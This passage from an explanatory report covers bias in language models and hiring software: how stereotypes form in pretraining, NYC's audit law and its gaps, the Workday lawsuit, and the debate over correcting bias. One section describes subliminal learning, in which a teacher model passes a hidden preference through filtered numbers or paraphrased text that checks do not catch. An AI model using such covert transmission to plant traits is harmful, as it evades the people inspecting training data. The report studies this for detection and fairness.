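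Gadhia and colleagues then searched the roughly 2.1 million example answers for a cause of the shift. Female words were only 7.7% more common than male ones, and most mentions of the 15 occupations referred to men. Neither fact explains the shift. The difference in prompts may have contributed, since the base model completed the opening of a story while the later versions received an instruction. But the odds kept rising between the later versions, which all received the same instruction.

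Stereotypes seem to enter a model early. Yahia and colleagues tested more than 780 saved versions of several models, and in a small OLMo 2 model most of the rise in bias came within the first 7% of pretraining. The team also measured how strongly pairs of words go together in the pretraining text, using pointwise mutual information:

PMI(x, y) = log [P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y))]

P(x, y) is the probability that the two words appear together, and P(x) and P(y) are their separate probabilities. If each word appears in 1% of passages, chance alone would put them together in 0.01%. If they appear together in 0.04%, the PMI is log 4. An untrained model's preferences showed no connection to PMI. From step 2,000 onwards, the models tended to prefer a stereotype more strongly when its words had a higher PMI in the data. We would expect this if models learn stereotypes as they learn the rest of language,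 from which words occur together. The finding is a correlation, because the researchers did not change the word pairings and retrain the models.

They also tested whether post-training replaces the internal basis of stereotypes learned in pretraining. They disrupted the model's processing of the word for the social group, which weakened its preference for the stereotype, and then restored the original activations at one point in the network to measure how much of the preference returned. Activations copied from the base model restored the preference in the post-trained model about as well as its own activations did. Post-training had therefore left the internal basis of the stereotype largely intact, at least in the three small models they compared.

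This does not necessarily contradict the large shift in OLMo 3, because the tests measure different things. Yahia and colleagues measured the probability of ready-made sentences, while Gadhia and colleagues examined stories the model wrote. Post-training can change whom a model writes about without changing which of two given sentences it assigns a higher probability.

### Preferences hidden in unrelated text

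All these methods assume that the bias is visible somewhere in the words. Subliminal learning casts doubt on this assumption. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues instructed a language model, the teacher, to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any sequence that referred to the preference and fine-tuned a student, another copy of the same model, on the remaining numbers. The student then named owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before fine-tuning.

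In March 2026, Gisler, He and Qiu repeated the test with ordinary sentences in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*. They wrote 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals, such as one about a software update, and instructed a teacher model with a preference for dolphins to paraphrase them faithfully. Another model checked that each paraphrase kept the meaning, and a keyword filter removed references to the animal. A second student learned from a teacher with no stated preference, so any difference between the students had to come from the first teacher's preference for dolphins.

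The student of the dolphin-loving teacher named dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than the other student did. The difference was 11.1 points for eagles and less than 4 points for elephants, wolves and owls. The result for owls could be due to chance. In another test, the sentences insulted the animal, for example by calling dolphins vicious bullies. The teacher paraphrased the insults accurately, and its student still came to prefer dolphins, by 18.1 points.

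These experiments mostly involved two copies of the same model and used arbitrary preferences that the researchers deliberately gave the teacher. They show a possible route by which a bias could pass through data that looks clean, but they do not measure societal bias, so they cannot show how often a preference for male engineers, for example, spreads this way. Attempts to pass preferences between different models have had mixed results. Gisler and colleagues did not have people check the paraphrases, so some may have slightly changed the meaning.

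If reading the data cannot reveal such an effect, a developer might try to predict it from the model's activations on that data. Wang, Xu and colleagues proposed a way to do this in *From Data to Behavior* (February 2026). Before training the student on the new data, they run it on that data and average its activations. They then add a multiple of that average to the model's activations while it answers a question such as "What is your favourite animal?" This resembles the edits that remove information about race, but its purpose is to imitate the effect of training. The table shows how often one model, Qwen3-14B, named each target.

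| Target | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The first two predictions are close. The method predicted a modest rise for Reagan, where training produced near-certainty, and a rise for New York, where training produced a collapse. The researchers also tried several multiples of the average and reported the best result. This probably makes the method look more accurate than it would be in practice, since a developer would not know in advance which multiple would work best. But a keyword search and a review by GPT-4o had found nothing suspicious in any of the four datasets, so even an unreliable warning may be useful. On this model, the method took about a fifth to a quarter as much computing time as the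 training.

### Models trained on model-written text

Subliminal learning matters in practice because developers increasingly train models on synthetic data, which is text that other models wrote. Such text can also amplify bias without subliminal learning. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, explains that models over-produce the most common patterns in their training data, and that each round of training on model-written text compounds this effect.

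Suppose 80% of the nurses in a set of biographies are women, odds of 4 to 1. Developers often set a model to choose likely words more often than their probabilities warrant. At a setting that squares the odds, a model trained on this set writes about female nurses 16 times as often as male ones, or 94% of the time. If a second model is trained on the first model's biographies and writes its own at the same setting, the odds become 256 to 1, and only about 0.4% of its nurses are men.

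Real experiments have produced smaller and less regular effects. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained a very small model on 27,752 real biographies and then had it write new ones for five rounds of further training. The model either continued the opening of a real biography or imitated three examples. Some runs kept training the previous round's model, while others began each round with a fresh copy of the starting model.

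After each round, the researchers tested how well the model could identify people's occupations from real biographies. The gap score in the table summarises how much its success differed between men and women. Before training on any synthetic data, the model had a gap score of 13.18 and scored 42.1% on MMLU, a general knowledge exam.

| Model trained in each round | Source of the new biographies | Gap after one round | Gap after five rounds | MMLU after five rounds |
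|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous round's | Continued openings | 15.84 | 19.38 | 32.1% |
| Previous round's | Imitated examples | 16.36 | 13.45 | 24.6% |
| Fresh copy | Continued openings | 17.51 | 17.92 | 39.1% |
| Fresh copy | Imitated examples | 16.39 | 18.90 | 37.3% |

The gap widened in the first round in all four settings, while the MMLU scores hardly changed or fell slightly. The early rounds support the conclusion of Proskurina and colleagues that bias can grow before a model shows obvious damage. The later rounds are harder to interpret because a model that performs poorly for every group can also have a small gap. In the second row, the gap returned almost to its starting level, but by then the model did no better on MMLU than random guessing among four options, and it was also worse at identifying occupations.

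Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, mixed real biographies with model-written ones, which made up between 5% and 50% of the training data. After training, the model identified men's occupations more accurately and women's less accurately. It also recommended higher salaries for both sexes, with a larger increase for men. The researchers had deliberately asked for biased biographies in most of these tests, so the results do not show the effect of ordinary synthetic data. But in a hiring task, biographies written without any request for bias produced the largest disparities, probably because the researchers had not balanced the number of men and women in them.

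Neither experiment involved a large commercial model, and developers usually mix synthetic text with human writing and filter it. How much these precautions reduce gaps between groups probably depends on whether anyone measures the gaps, since a filter that checks only for quality would not detect that all the nurses in the text are women.

### What provenance records could settle

A provenance record lists where each training text came from, who or what wrote it, and which filters it passed through. Gisler and colleagues suggest that such records may still help when inspecting the text fails. If a record identifies the model that wrote the synthetic data, a developer can run paired tests on that model before using its output. The record would also show whether teacher and student are copies of the same model, the case in which subliminal learning is best established. A log of deleted documents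 would let outsiders check whose writing a filter removes. Researchers could do this for C4 only because versions with and without the filter exist.

Records of where data came from do not show whether the data are fair or true. The insurance company may know exactly which manager gave each rating and when, but may still be unable to tell biased ratings from correct ones. Complete records may not explain a model's behaviour either. The training data for OLMo 3 are public, but Gadhia and colleagues still could not find what made the model write about more women.

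To prove that a source caused a bias, someone would have to retrain the model without it and compare the two versions, using several random seeds for each. Few organisations could afford this for a large model. Estimating the source's influence is cheaper, but *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that a single type of method may give an incomplete picture, and that someone acting in bad faith could choose the method that supports their claim. A developer accused of using biased data and the person accusing it could each produce an estimate in their own favour.

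## Bias audits required by law, and what lawsuits reveal

A company that tests its own software can choose what to measure and whether to publish the result. A law can limit that freedom by requiring an outside audit, and a court can order the company to hand over its records. New York City was the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software, so its Local Law 144 has the longest record of what such a requirement achieves.

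### What New York City requires

The city began enforcing the law in July 2023. An employer that screens applicants with an automated tool must have an independent auditor test the tool every year, and must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. Under the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), if the tool selects people or sorts them into classes, the auditor calculates the selection rate and impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. The table shows five of the 14 combined groups in the department's example, which uses invented applicants.

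| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.00 |
| Asian women | 295 | 135 | 45.8% | 0.88 |
| Black women | 164 | 75 | 45.7% | 0.88 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.81 |
| Native American women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.79 |

If the software gives scores instead, the auditor finds the median score of all applicants and compares the share of each group that scored above it.

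The auditor may leave out the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In the example, only Native American women, who are 0.7% of the applicants, have a ratio below 0.8. The auditor could omit that ratio, but the summary would still have to state how many of them applied and their selection rate. The exception has a statistical reason, since one more selection would have raised their ratio to 0.90.

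The law sets no minimum ratio. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), employers do not have to act on an audit's results. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the software without breaking this law, though a rejected applicant could still sue under other laws. The required calculations also leave out age and disability.

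### Who decides whether a tool is covered

The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion drawn from other factors. Suppose two companies use the same software. One interviews the 20 applicants with the highest scores. The other tells its recruiters to give the score and the cover letter equal weight. Only the first needs an audit, even if the second company's recruiters follow the score almost as closely in practice.

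Each employer decides which description fits. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) calls this discretion "unfettered", which seems fair, because an outsider would have to know how recruiters weigh the score to challenge the employer's decision. Software that searches a bank of résumés for people to invite is exempt, because those people have not applied for a specific job. The duty falls on the employer, not the vendor, although the vendor usually holds the data and the model.

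For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023 as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The students found audits from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York, 14 had posted audits and 12 had posted notices. The students did not apply for any jobs, so they would have missed notices that employers sent by email or post. The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell University's graduates, and other employers may behave differently.

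The search found no published audit for about 95% of the employers, but it cannot show how many of them broke the law. An employer without a published audit might not use such software, might have decided that its recruiters give the score too little weight for the law to apply, or might have commissioned an audit and kept the result private. Researchers can therefore count the employers that comply but not those that fail to, an uncertainty that Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and another had stopped using its tools for jobs in New York.

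The audits that employers publish may be the favourable ones. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. In a companion study, auditors said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, break the four-fifths rule. Several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search, and the researchers could not establish why.

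The law is meant to expose bias, but employers with the worst audit results have the strongest financial reason not to publish them. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year, while a published audit showing a gap between groups could help applicants win a lawsuit that costs the employer much more. The law firm Ogletree points out that a disparate-impact amendment to New York State's human rights law makes it riskier to use a tool whose audit shows such a gap.

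### The Comptroller's review of enforcement

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings, published in December 2025. City officials had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems when they checked the same companies.

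*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that the 17 potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the way employers posted the results. (Timko and Schmidt write for DCI, a consulting firm that conducts such audits.) Nobody has confirmed the violations, and one company could account for several. All 32 companies had published an audit, so the review also cannot show how many other companies should have published one.

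The city relies mainly on complaints but rarely receives any. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline, 75% of the calls never reached the department responsible. An operator told one caller to complain to the employer that was allegedly breaking the law. Even if the hotline worked, an applicant who never received a notice might not complain, because they might not know that software was involved.

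The department accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to track complaints properly and to consult the city's technology office. But it declined to study why it receives so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations in other ways, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. It cited limited resources and said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. The second reason is weak because the department had done little to look for such evidence.

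The department may now be more willing to act. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that the department has more staff, more money and a more aggressive approach under a new commissioner, Sam Levine. The law itself has changed little. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees but does not amend the audit rules.

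Newer state laws take other approaches. The Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) describes an Illinois law that forbids discriminatory uses of AI in employment, including the use of postcodes as a proxy. Connecticut requires employers to disclose their use of such tools but not to audit them, although a court may consider an employer's bias testing.

### How an audit's design can decide its result

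An employer that publishes an audit can influence the result through the data it supplies. The city allows auditors to pool data from several employers that use the same tool. An employer may rely on the pooled audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. The city sets no minimum contribution and doesn't require the employers to have hired for the same kind of job.

The insurance company's software passed 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.6. Suppose the vendor adds these records to those of 9,800 applicants elsewhere, half of them women, where the software passed 50% of each sex. The pooled rates are 50% for men and 49.6% for women:

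(2,450 + 30) ÷ 5,000 = 49.6%

The ratio is now 0.99. The company can post this result even though its own use of the software fails the four-fifths rule by a wide margin.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, tried to collect every audit published up to November 2024 and found 116 audits in 44 reports. They often could not tell how much of an employer's own data its posted audit included. Some employers' reports contained identical results, apparently from the same analysis.

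If there is too little real data, the rules permit "test data", which 16% of the reports used. The city has set no requirements for such data. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function, and another used test data in which every group had the same selection rate. Random scores have no connection to race or sex, so an audit that uses them will rarely find a gap between groups, no matter how the software treats real people.

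An audit's result also depends on which jobs the auditor combines and which group she compares the others with. Auditors may combine different jobs, which hid most of the adverse impact in pymetrics' models. Gerchick and colleagues could not identify the job in 62% of the audits. To see the effect of the comparison group, suppose a tool passes 50% of Asian, 40% of white and 34% of Black applicants. The rules require comparing each group with the most selected one, here Asian applicants, which gives a ratio of 0.68 for Black applicants. Comparing them with white applicants instead gives 0.85. In 54% of the audits at least one ratio was above 1, which is impossible if every group is compared with the most selected one. Most of these cases seem to have arisen because auditors interpreted the rules differently on which groups may serve as the comparison.

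For software that gives scores, the required measure may have little to do with the employer's decisions. Suppose 52 of 100 men and 48 of 100 women score above the median, a ratio of 0.92. The company interviews only the 20 people with the highest scores, 14 men and six women, so the ratio for interviews is 0.43. The rules require the auditor to report only the first ratio.

Despite this freedom, 53% of the audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This percentage can't be compared directly with Wright and colleagues' nine ratios in 386, because it counts audits rather than ratios. A full audit contains 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race and 14 for the combinations. If an audit reported 20 ratios and each had an independent 3% chance of falling below 0.8, 46% of such audits would contain at least one low ratio. Some of the low ratios may therefore be due to chance in small groups.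 None came from comparisons by sex alone, where the groups are usually large.

### When nobody knows the applicants' race

Many applicants do not state their race or sex, and some employers do not ask. Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of the audits lacked this information for some applicants. In several, the people missing this information outnumbered those included. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even though its calculations left out the vast majority of applicants.

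The possible effect is easy to calculate. If a group has *a* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and another *x* applicants have not stated their group, the true selection rate lies between these limits:

s ÷ (a + x) and (s + x) ÷ (a + x)

In the city's example, the tool selected 95 of 226 Black men, and the published ratio of their selection rate to that of white men is 0.81. The records lacked the sex or race of 250 other people. If the rate for white men stays the same, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.38 to 1.39. Both limits assume that all 250 were Black men, with the tool rejecting all of them at the lower limit and selecting all of them at the upper.

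Gerchick and colleagues calculated such limits for the real audits that disclosed how much data was missing, and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing people are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%. This assumption could also be wrong, because people who withhold their race may differ from those who state it.

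Employers already know how many of the unknown applicants the tool selected, and auditors could use that number to narrow the limits. Suppose the tool selected 120 of the 250. In the worst case for Black men, all 130 rejected applicants are Black men and none of the 120 selected applicants are, which gives a ratio of 0.51. In the best case, the ratio is 1.19, so the range is still wide. The city does not require this calculation.

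Another option is to estimate each person's race from name and address, as Meta does for its housing advertisements. New York forbids this in its bias audits, and the arithmetic shows one reason to be cautious. Suppose software passes 50% of white applicants and 38% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.76. There are equal numbers of each, and the estimates are right 80% of the time for both groups. The people labelled white are then a mixture of 80% white and 20% Black applicants, and the reverse holds for those labelled Black:

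0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 38% = 47.6%

0.8 × 38% + 0.2 × 50% = 40.4%

The ratio appears to be 0.85, so the software passes the four-fifths rule, but only because some of the race labels are wrong. An auditor who knew that 20% of the labels were wrong could correct for this. The visible gap would be 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 of the true gap, so she could divide the visible 7.2 points by 0.6 to get the true 12. But to find the error rate, she would need the true race of at least a sample of applicants.

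Even that correction assumes that errors in the estimates are unrelated to the software's decisions. An address identifies Black applicants more reliably in a segregated neighbourhood than in a mixed one. If the software also rejects people from segregated neighbourhoods more often, the estimates could exaggerate the gap instead of hiding it.

### The European Union's rule on sensitive data

In the European Union, a company that wants to ask applicants about race must also comply with the General Data Protection Regulation, which generally forbids processing "special categories" of personal data. These include ethnic origin, religion and health but not sex or age. The EU's AI Act of 2024 made an exception that let providers of high-risk systems, which include software for hiring and credit scoring, use such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

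The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the Act, has changed this rule. It was published as Regulation 2026/1744 of 8 July (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026) and came into force on 27 July (AKOS, *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The European Commission had proposed opening the exception to providers and deployers of all AI systems and models. The final text extends the legal basis for certain bias-detection work (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026), but negotiators restored the standard of strict necessity (Mondaq, *Digital omnibus on AI*).

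The exception now has its own article, 4a. According to DLA Piper, a provider of a high-risk system must meet all of several conditions, one of which is that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective. An auditor calculating impact ratios could probably meet this condition, because invented applicants cannot show how real ones fared. It may be harder to meet for a paired test, which works with invented applicants.

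The amendments also postpone the requirements for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Leaseurope (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, which would include most hiring software, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. Even if companies are allowed to use sensitive data, their records may still have gaps because applicants may prefer not to answer.

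### Mobley v. Workday

A lawsuit can produce evidence that an employer would not normally publish. The best-known US case about hiring software is *Mobley v. Workday*, which began in 2023. Workday sells software that employers use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through it and that every employer rejected him. The case covers alleged discrimination by race and sex, and also by age and disability, which New York's audits omit.

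The Workday case also tests whether a vendor can be liable. Anti-discrimination law mainly concerns employers, and Workday says its customers make the hiring decisions. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case continue on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent by screening applicants for them. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval to a collective action over age discrimination, which lets people with similar claims join a single case. More than 15,000 people have joined.

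In June 2026, Workday failed to have claims under California law removed from the AI bias suit against it. Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports that the judge considered the company's California headquarters a sufficient basis for those claims. State claims could become more important if federal courts accept the Justice Department's objections to disparate-impact liability under federal law.

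Workday filed two court papers on 10 November 2026, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). One opposes a class action that could cover millions of applicants. The other asks the judge to break up the age collective, which would leave its members to sue individually (also reported in Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*). A hearing on both is due on 9 March 2027.

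The filings contain details that no applicant could have known. The case concerns three features. One compares a résumé with a job posting, another measures how well an application matches the job, and the third finds past applicants for recruiters. Two companies built them using different data, and each employer decides whether to switch them on. According to Workday, of the employers that rejected the people who gave statements, 112 had enabled at least one feature and nearly 500 had not. Many people may therefore have blamed software that never assessed them.

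Workday argues that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from both sets of employers. This is weak evidence that the features made no difference. People join such a lawsuit because employers rejected them, so their statements would describe rejection whether or not the software was biased. A useful comparison would need the results of all applicants, including successful ones, at both sets of employers.

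The data the two sides have exchanged may not allow even that comparison for the age claim. Workday says that the data do not include applicants' ages, that the plaintiffs' expert therefore did not analyse age, and that the expert also declined to give an opinion on what caused the rejections. The lawsuit has run into the same obstacle as the New York audits, and a court cannot order a company to disclose records it never made.

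These are one side's arguments, and as of early December 2026, no court has decided whether Workday's tools discriminate. Wright and colleagues mention an earlier US case about automated hiring, settled in 2023, in which the software automatically rejected all older applicants. A plain rule like that is much easier to prove than a difference in rates across thousands of employers.

*AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) describes another case, *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, in which the plaintiffs argue that the federal law on consumer reports, such as credit reports, also covers applicants' scores. That law gives people the right to see and dispute what a report contains. If the argument succeeds, applicants could learn how software scored them without first proving discrimination.

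### What an audit would need

For a missing audit to be informative, a city would have to require every employer above a certain size to file either an audit or a signed statement that it uses no covered tool. Gerchick and colleagues make a similar recommendation, that employers register an audit with the enforcing agency before using a tool. They also want the agency to keep all audits in one public place, because some employers replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address. It would also help to define a covered tool more simply, as any software that scores or ranks applicants, so that the law's scope does not depend on how much weight recruiters say they give the score.

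The auditor would need results for each employer and job, using the cut-off that the employer applies. She would also need to publish the range of ratios possible given the missing data. If that range extends from 0.5 to 1.2, she cannot tell whether the tool has an adverse impact.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that New York's rules leave the auditor to decide how to access the system, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An auditor with access to the software could add paired tests to the impact ratios, since each can detect bias that the other misses.

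An auditor needs many applicants to detect bias in a tool's results for a single job. Suppose the tool passes 50% of men and 40% of women, a ratio of 0.8. The auditor needs about 390 applicants of each sex to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap with a standard significance test. If the rates are 10% and 8%, the ratio is still 0.8, but she needs about 3,200 of each. Few jobs attract that many applicants, which is the best argument for pooling data.

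An auditor can still pool the data without hiding the gaps by comparing men and women within each job and then combining the differences, rather than comparing totals for all applicants. In the earlier example of a warehouse and a bank, this method would reveal the gap that the totals hid.

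## The dispute over how far bias can and should be corrected

An audit can show that a system passes fewer women than men, but not what anyone should do about the gap. Some researchers would correct the software because they think software is easier to change than people. Others doubt that correction helps much if the system serves a harmful purpose. The US Justice Department objects to legal pressure to correct unequal results because it thinks this pressure leads employers to discriminate.

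### Whether software is easier to correct than people

Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein (2018) argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* that algorithms can make discrimination easier to detect. A manager who prefers men may deny it or not know it, and nobody can make him judge the same applicant afresh as if she were a man. An investigator can run the same application through software as many times as needed. The software's developers also have to choose which outcome to predict, which facts to consider and how to train the model. With access to the data, an investigator can change one of these choices at a time and see how the gap between men and women changes.

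The insurance company's software had a gap of 20 points between men and women. Suppose an investigator retrains it on an independent assessment of employees' work instead of the managers' ratings, and the gap falls to 12 points. Adding a skills test to the inputs reduces it to 7, and a different training method reduces it to 5. The managers' ratings then account for 8 points, the missing test for 5 and the original training method for 2. The remaining 5 points do not come from any choice she tested, and may reflect disadvantages that applicants faced earlier in life. These shares are rough, because they can depend on the order in which she makes the changes, but no investigator could work out even rough shares for a manager's judgement.

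Mullainathan has studied bias in both people and software. The 2004 résumé experiment he helped run could only measure employers' preferences, whereas the hospital study he co-wrote found that changing the label the software was trained to predict reduced its bias.

Kleinberg and his co-authors say their claim holds only if the law makes companies keep their data and let investigators examine it. Critics can object that this condition is rarely met. New York employers decide for themselves whether the city's audit law covers their software. The researchers who studied pymetrics lost access to its data at the end of 2025. The federal government may also collect less data. The EEOC (2026) proposed in July to stop requiring the EEO-1 report, in which private employers count their workers by race, sex and type of job, along with five related reports. These counts can help a regulator decide which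 employers to investigate, although they don't show how software works.

Defenders of this view can reply that poor access is a fault of the law, which legislators can correct by ordering companies to keep their training data and every version of their models. No law can produce a record of a manager's thoughts. Anyone can also run a paired test on a public language model, although an outsider would not know the employer's prompt.

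This reply is more convincing about finding bias than about fixing it. Amsterdam had full access to its own welfare model, but the correction still failed on new applicants. Investigators also cannot tell whether the records behind a model are right just by rerunning it.

### Whether debiasing addresses the main harm

*Beyond Debiasing*, a 2021 report by Balayn and Gürses for the advocacy network European Digital Rights (EDRi), argues that a system can treat groups equally and still do harm. It criticises European Union policy documents for suggesting that a "debiased" dataset guarantees that a system will not discriminate, even though bias can also arise in the model and its outputs. EDRi commissioned the report but did not adopt it as its own position.

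The report also describes limits of the methods themselves. No model can satisfy every fairness requirement at once, and engineers often need sensitive data that they do not have. Researchers have tested the methods in only a few areas, often with an American idea of discrimination, and have rarely checked whether the results hold elsewhere. Later experiments on language models support this last criticism, since several corrections worked less well on new tasks. Balayn and Gürses accept debiasing for the narrow applications that suit it, but ask policymakers to stop presenting it as a general solution.

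Their larger objection is that if regulators rely on debiasing, the company that provides a system gets to decide what counts as discrimination, when it occurs and how much correction is enough. The report warns against "shifting political problems into the domain of design dominated by commercial actors". It recommends that the people a system affects be able to contest it and trigger an independent audit, and that auditors examine the system's objectives as well as its results.

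Some objectives, such as judging character from a face, have no sound basis. Software that guessed applicants' honesty from their photographs would be unacceptable even if it rejected equal shares of men and women.

Balayn and Gürses also recommend hard limits on access to sensitive data, because collecting it could increase the surveillance of minorities. This recommendation is harder to combine with auditing, because an auditor who does not know applicants' race cannot calculate a selection rate for each racial group.

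In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2022), Ben Green applies a similar view to the impossibility theorems. He argues that the theorems seem so restrictive because people examine a single decision and take everything before and after it as given. Governments can also reduce the inequalities that make base rates differ, and can limit the harm that follows from an unfavourable prediction.

Suppose a court's software wrongly predicts that 150 people in one group and 90 in another will miss their hearings. If the court jails everyone with this prediction, 240 people lose their freedom by mistake. If it sends them a reminder and offers them transport instead, the theorems still hold and the error rates differ as much as before, but a mistake does the defendant almost no harm.

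The best objection is that refusing an imperfect tool can leave a worse human process in place. Reducing inequality may take decades, but courts have to decide about defendants now. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) simulated the use of a risk model with New York City bail records. They estimated that judges using it could have jailed up to 42% fewer defendants without an increase in crime, while also reducing racial disparities. If the estimate is roughly right, a city that rejects such a model on principle keeps many people in jail unnecessarily.

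Green's side can answer that a city can also change the human process, for example by jailing fewer people, simplifying its welfare forms or retraining its caseworkers. Amsterdam probably lost little by dropping Smart Check and returning to its caseworkers, since the model had done no better than they had. A full comparison would also include what else the city could have done with the money it spent on the project. This answer is weaker if the city rejects the tool and then changes nothing.

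### Whether correction is itself discrimination

The third position comes from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law. In an opinion issued on 9 June 2026, the office concluded that disparate-impact liability under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law against employment discrimination, was unconstitutional as the EEOC applied it. The commission's chair, Andrea Lucas, had requested the opinion.

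The liability goes back to the 1971 Supreme Court case *Griggs v. Duke Power*. The company required some workers to have a high-school education or pass a general intelligence test. Both requirements excluded Black workers at a higher rate than white workers, and neither was significantly related to job performance. The Court held that such requirements could be unlawful even if the employer did not intend to discriminate. Congress added rules for these cases to Title VII in 1991.

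According to the opinion, nearly every job requirement affects some protected group more than others. An employer who fears a lawsuit therefore has a reason to look at the racial results of its hiring and adjust them. The Constitution forbids the government from discriminating by race, so the government may not push employers to discriminate either.

The opinion's main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The city of New Haven, Connecticut, threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done better and the city feared a disparate-impact claim. The Supreme Court ruled that this was itself unlawful disparate treatment. The Office of Legal Counsel would keep disparate-impact liability only to uncover practices likely to involve intentional discrimination. It proposes three changes, which the table lists in the order they would arise in a lawsuit.

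| Step | Existing approach | Proposed change |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The applicant must show that a particular practice causes the disparity. EEOC guidelines also expect the employer to look for the source. | The applicant must allege facts that support the claim from the start, and must later prove that outside factors or other practices did not cause the disparity. |
| Justification | The employer must show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Under the guidelines, it does this mainly with a validation study. | The employer need only show that the practice is a reasonable way to serve a valid purpose. Aptitude tests and background checks count as job-related unless someone proves otherwise. |
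| Alternative | The applicant can still win if the employer refuses an equally effective practice with less disparate impact. | The applicant must prove that the alternative is equally effective, taking cost into account. If that is reasonably debatable, the employer's view prevails. |

Suppose the insurance company's software rejects a woman and she sues. Under the existing approach, the company would need evidence that high scorers do better work. Under the proposed one, it could reply that imitating experienced managers is a reasonable way to choose claims handlers. The woman would then have to prove that an equally good model with a smaller gap exists, which she could hardly do without the company's data. The last change would also settle disputes like the one between the lender Upstart and its monitor, who never agreed on whether a fairer model was accurate enough. In a hiring case under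 the proposed approach, Upstart's doubts would probably have been enough for it to win.

The opinion also seems to leave employers at legal risk whether or not they mitigate bias. Under the opinion, even a race-neutral action is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance. An engineer who has two equally accurate models and picks one because its racial gap is smaller seems to fit that description. Yet the opinion also treats an employer's refusal of an equally effective alternative as possible evidence of discrimination.

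Applicants could still use statistics as evidence of intentional discrimination and sue an employer whose software favours names associated with one race, because that is disparate treatment. The opinion does not address disparate-impact claims about age, which make up a large part of the Workday case. It also states that the doctrine protects white people and men on the same terms as everyone else.

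The law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson replied in November 2026. Their abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026). They argue that Title VII expressly includes the disparate-impact standard, and that the standard is consistent with the Constitution and does not require racial proportionality. They also object that the opinion offers no evidence that the doctrine forces employers to discriminate.

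The three steps support their position on proportionality. An employer may keep a test that predicts good work, however unequal the results, unless an equally effective alternative exists. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), who chaired the EEOC before Lucas, similarly describes the law as a check on whether any screening device measures what the job requires.

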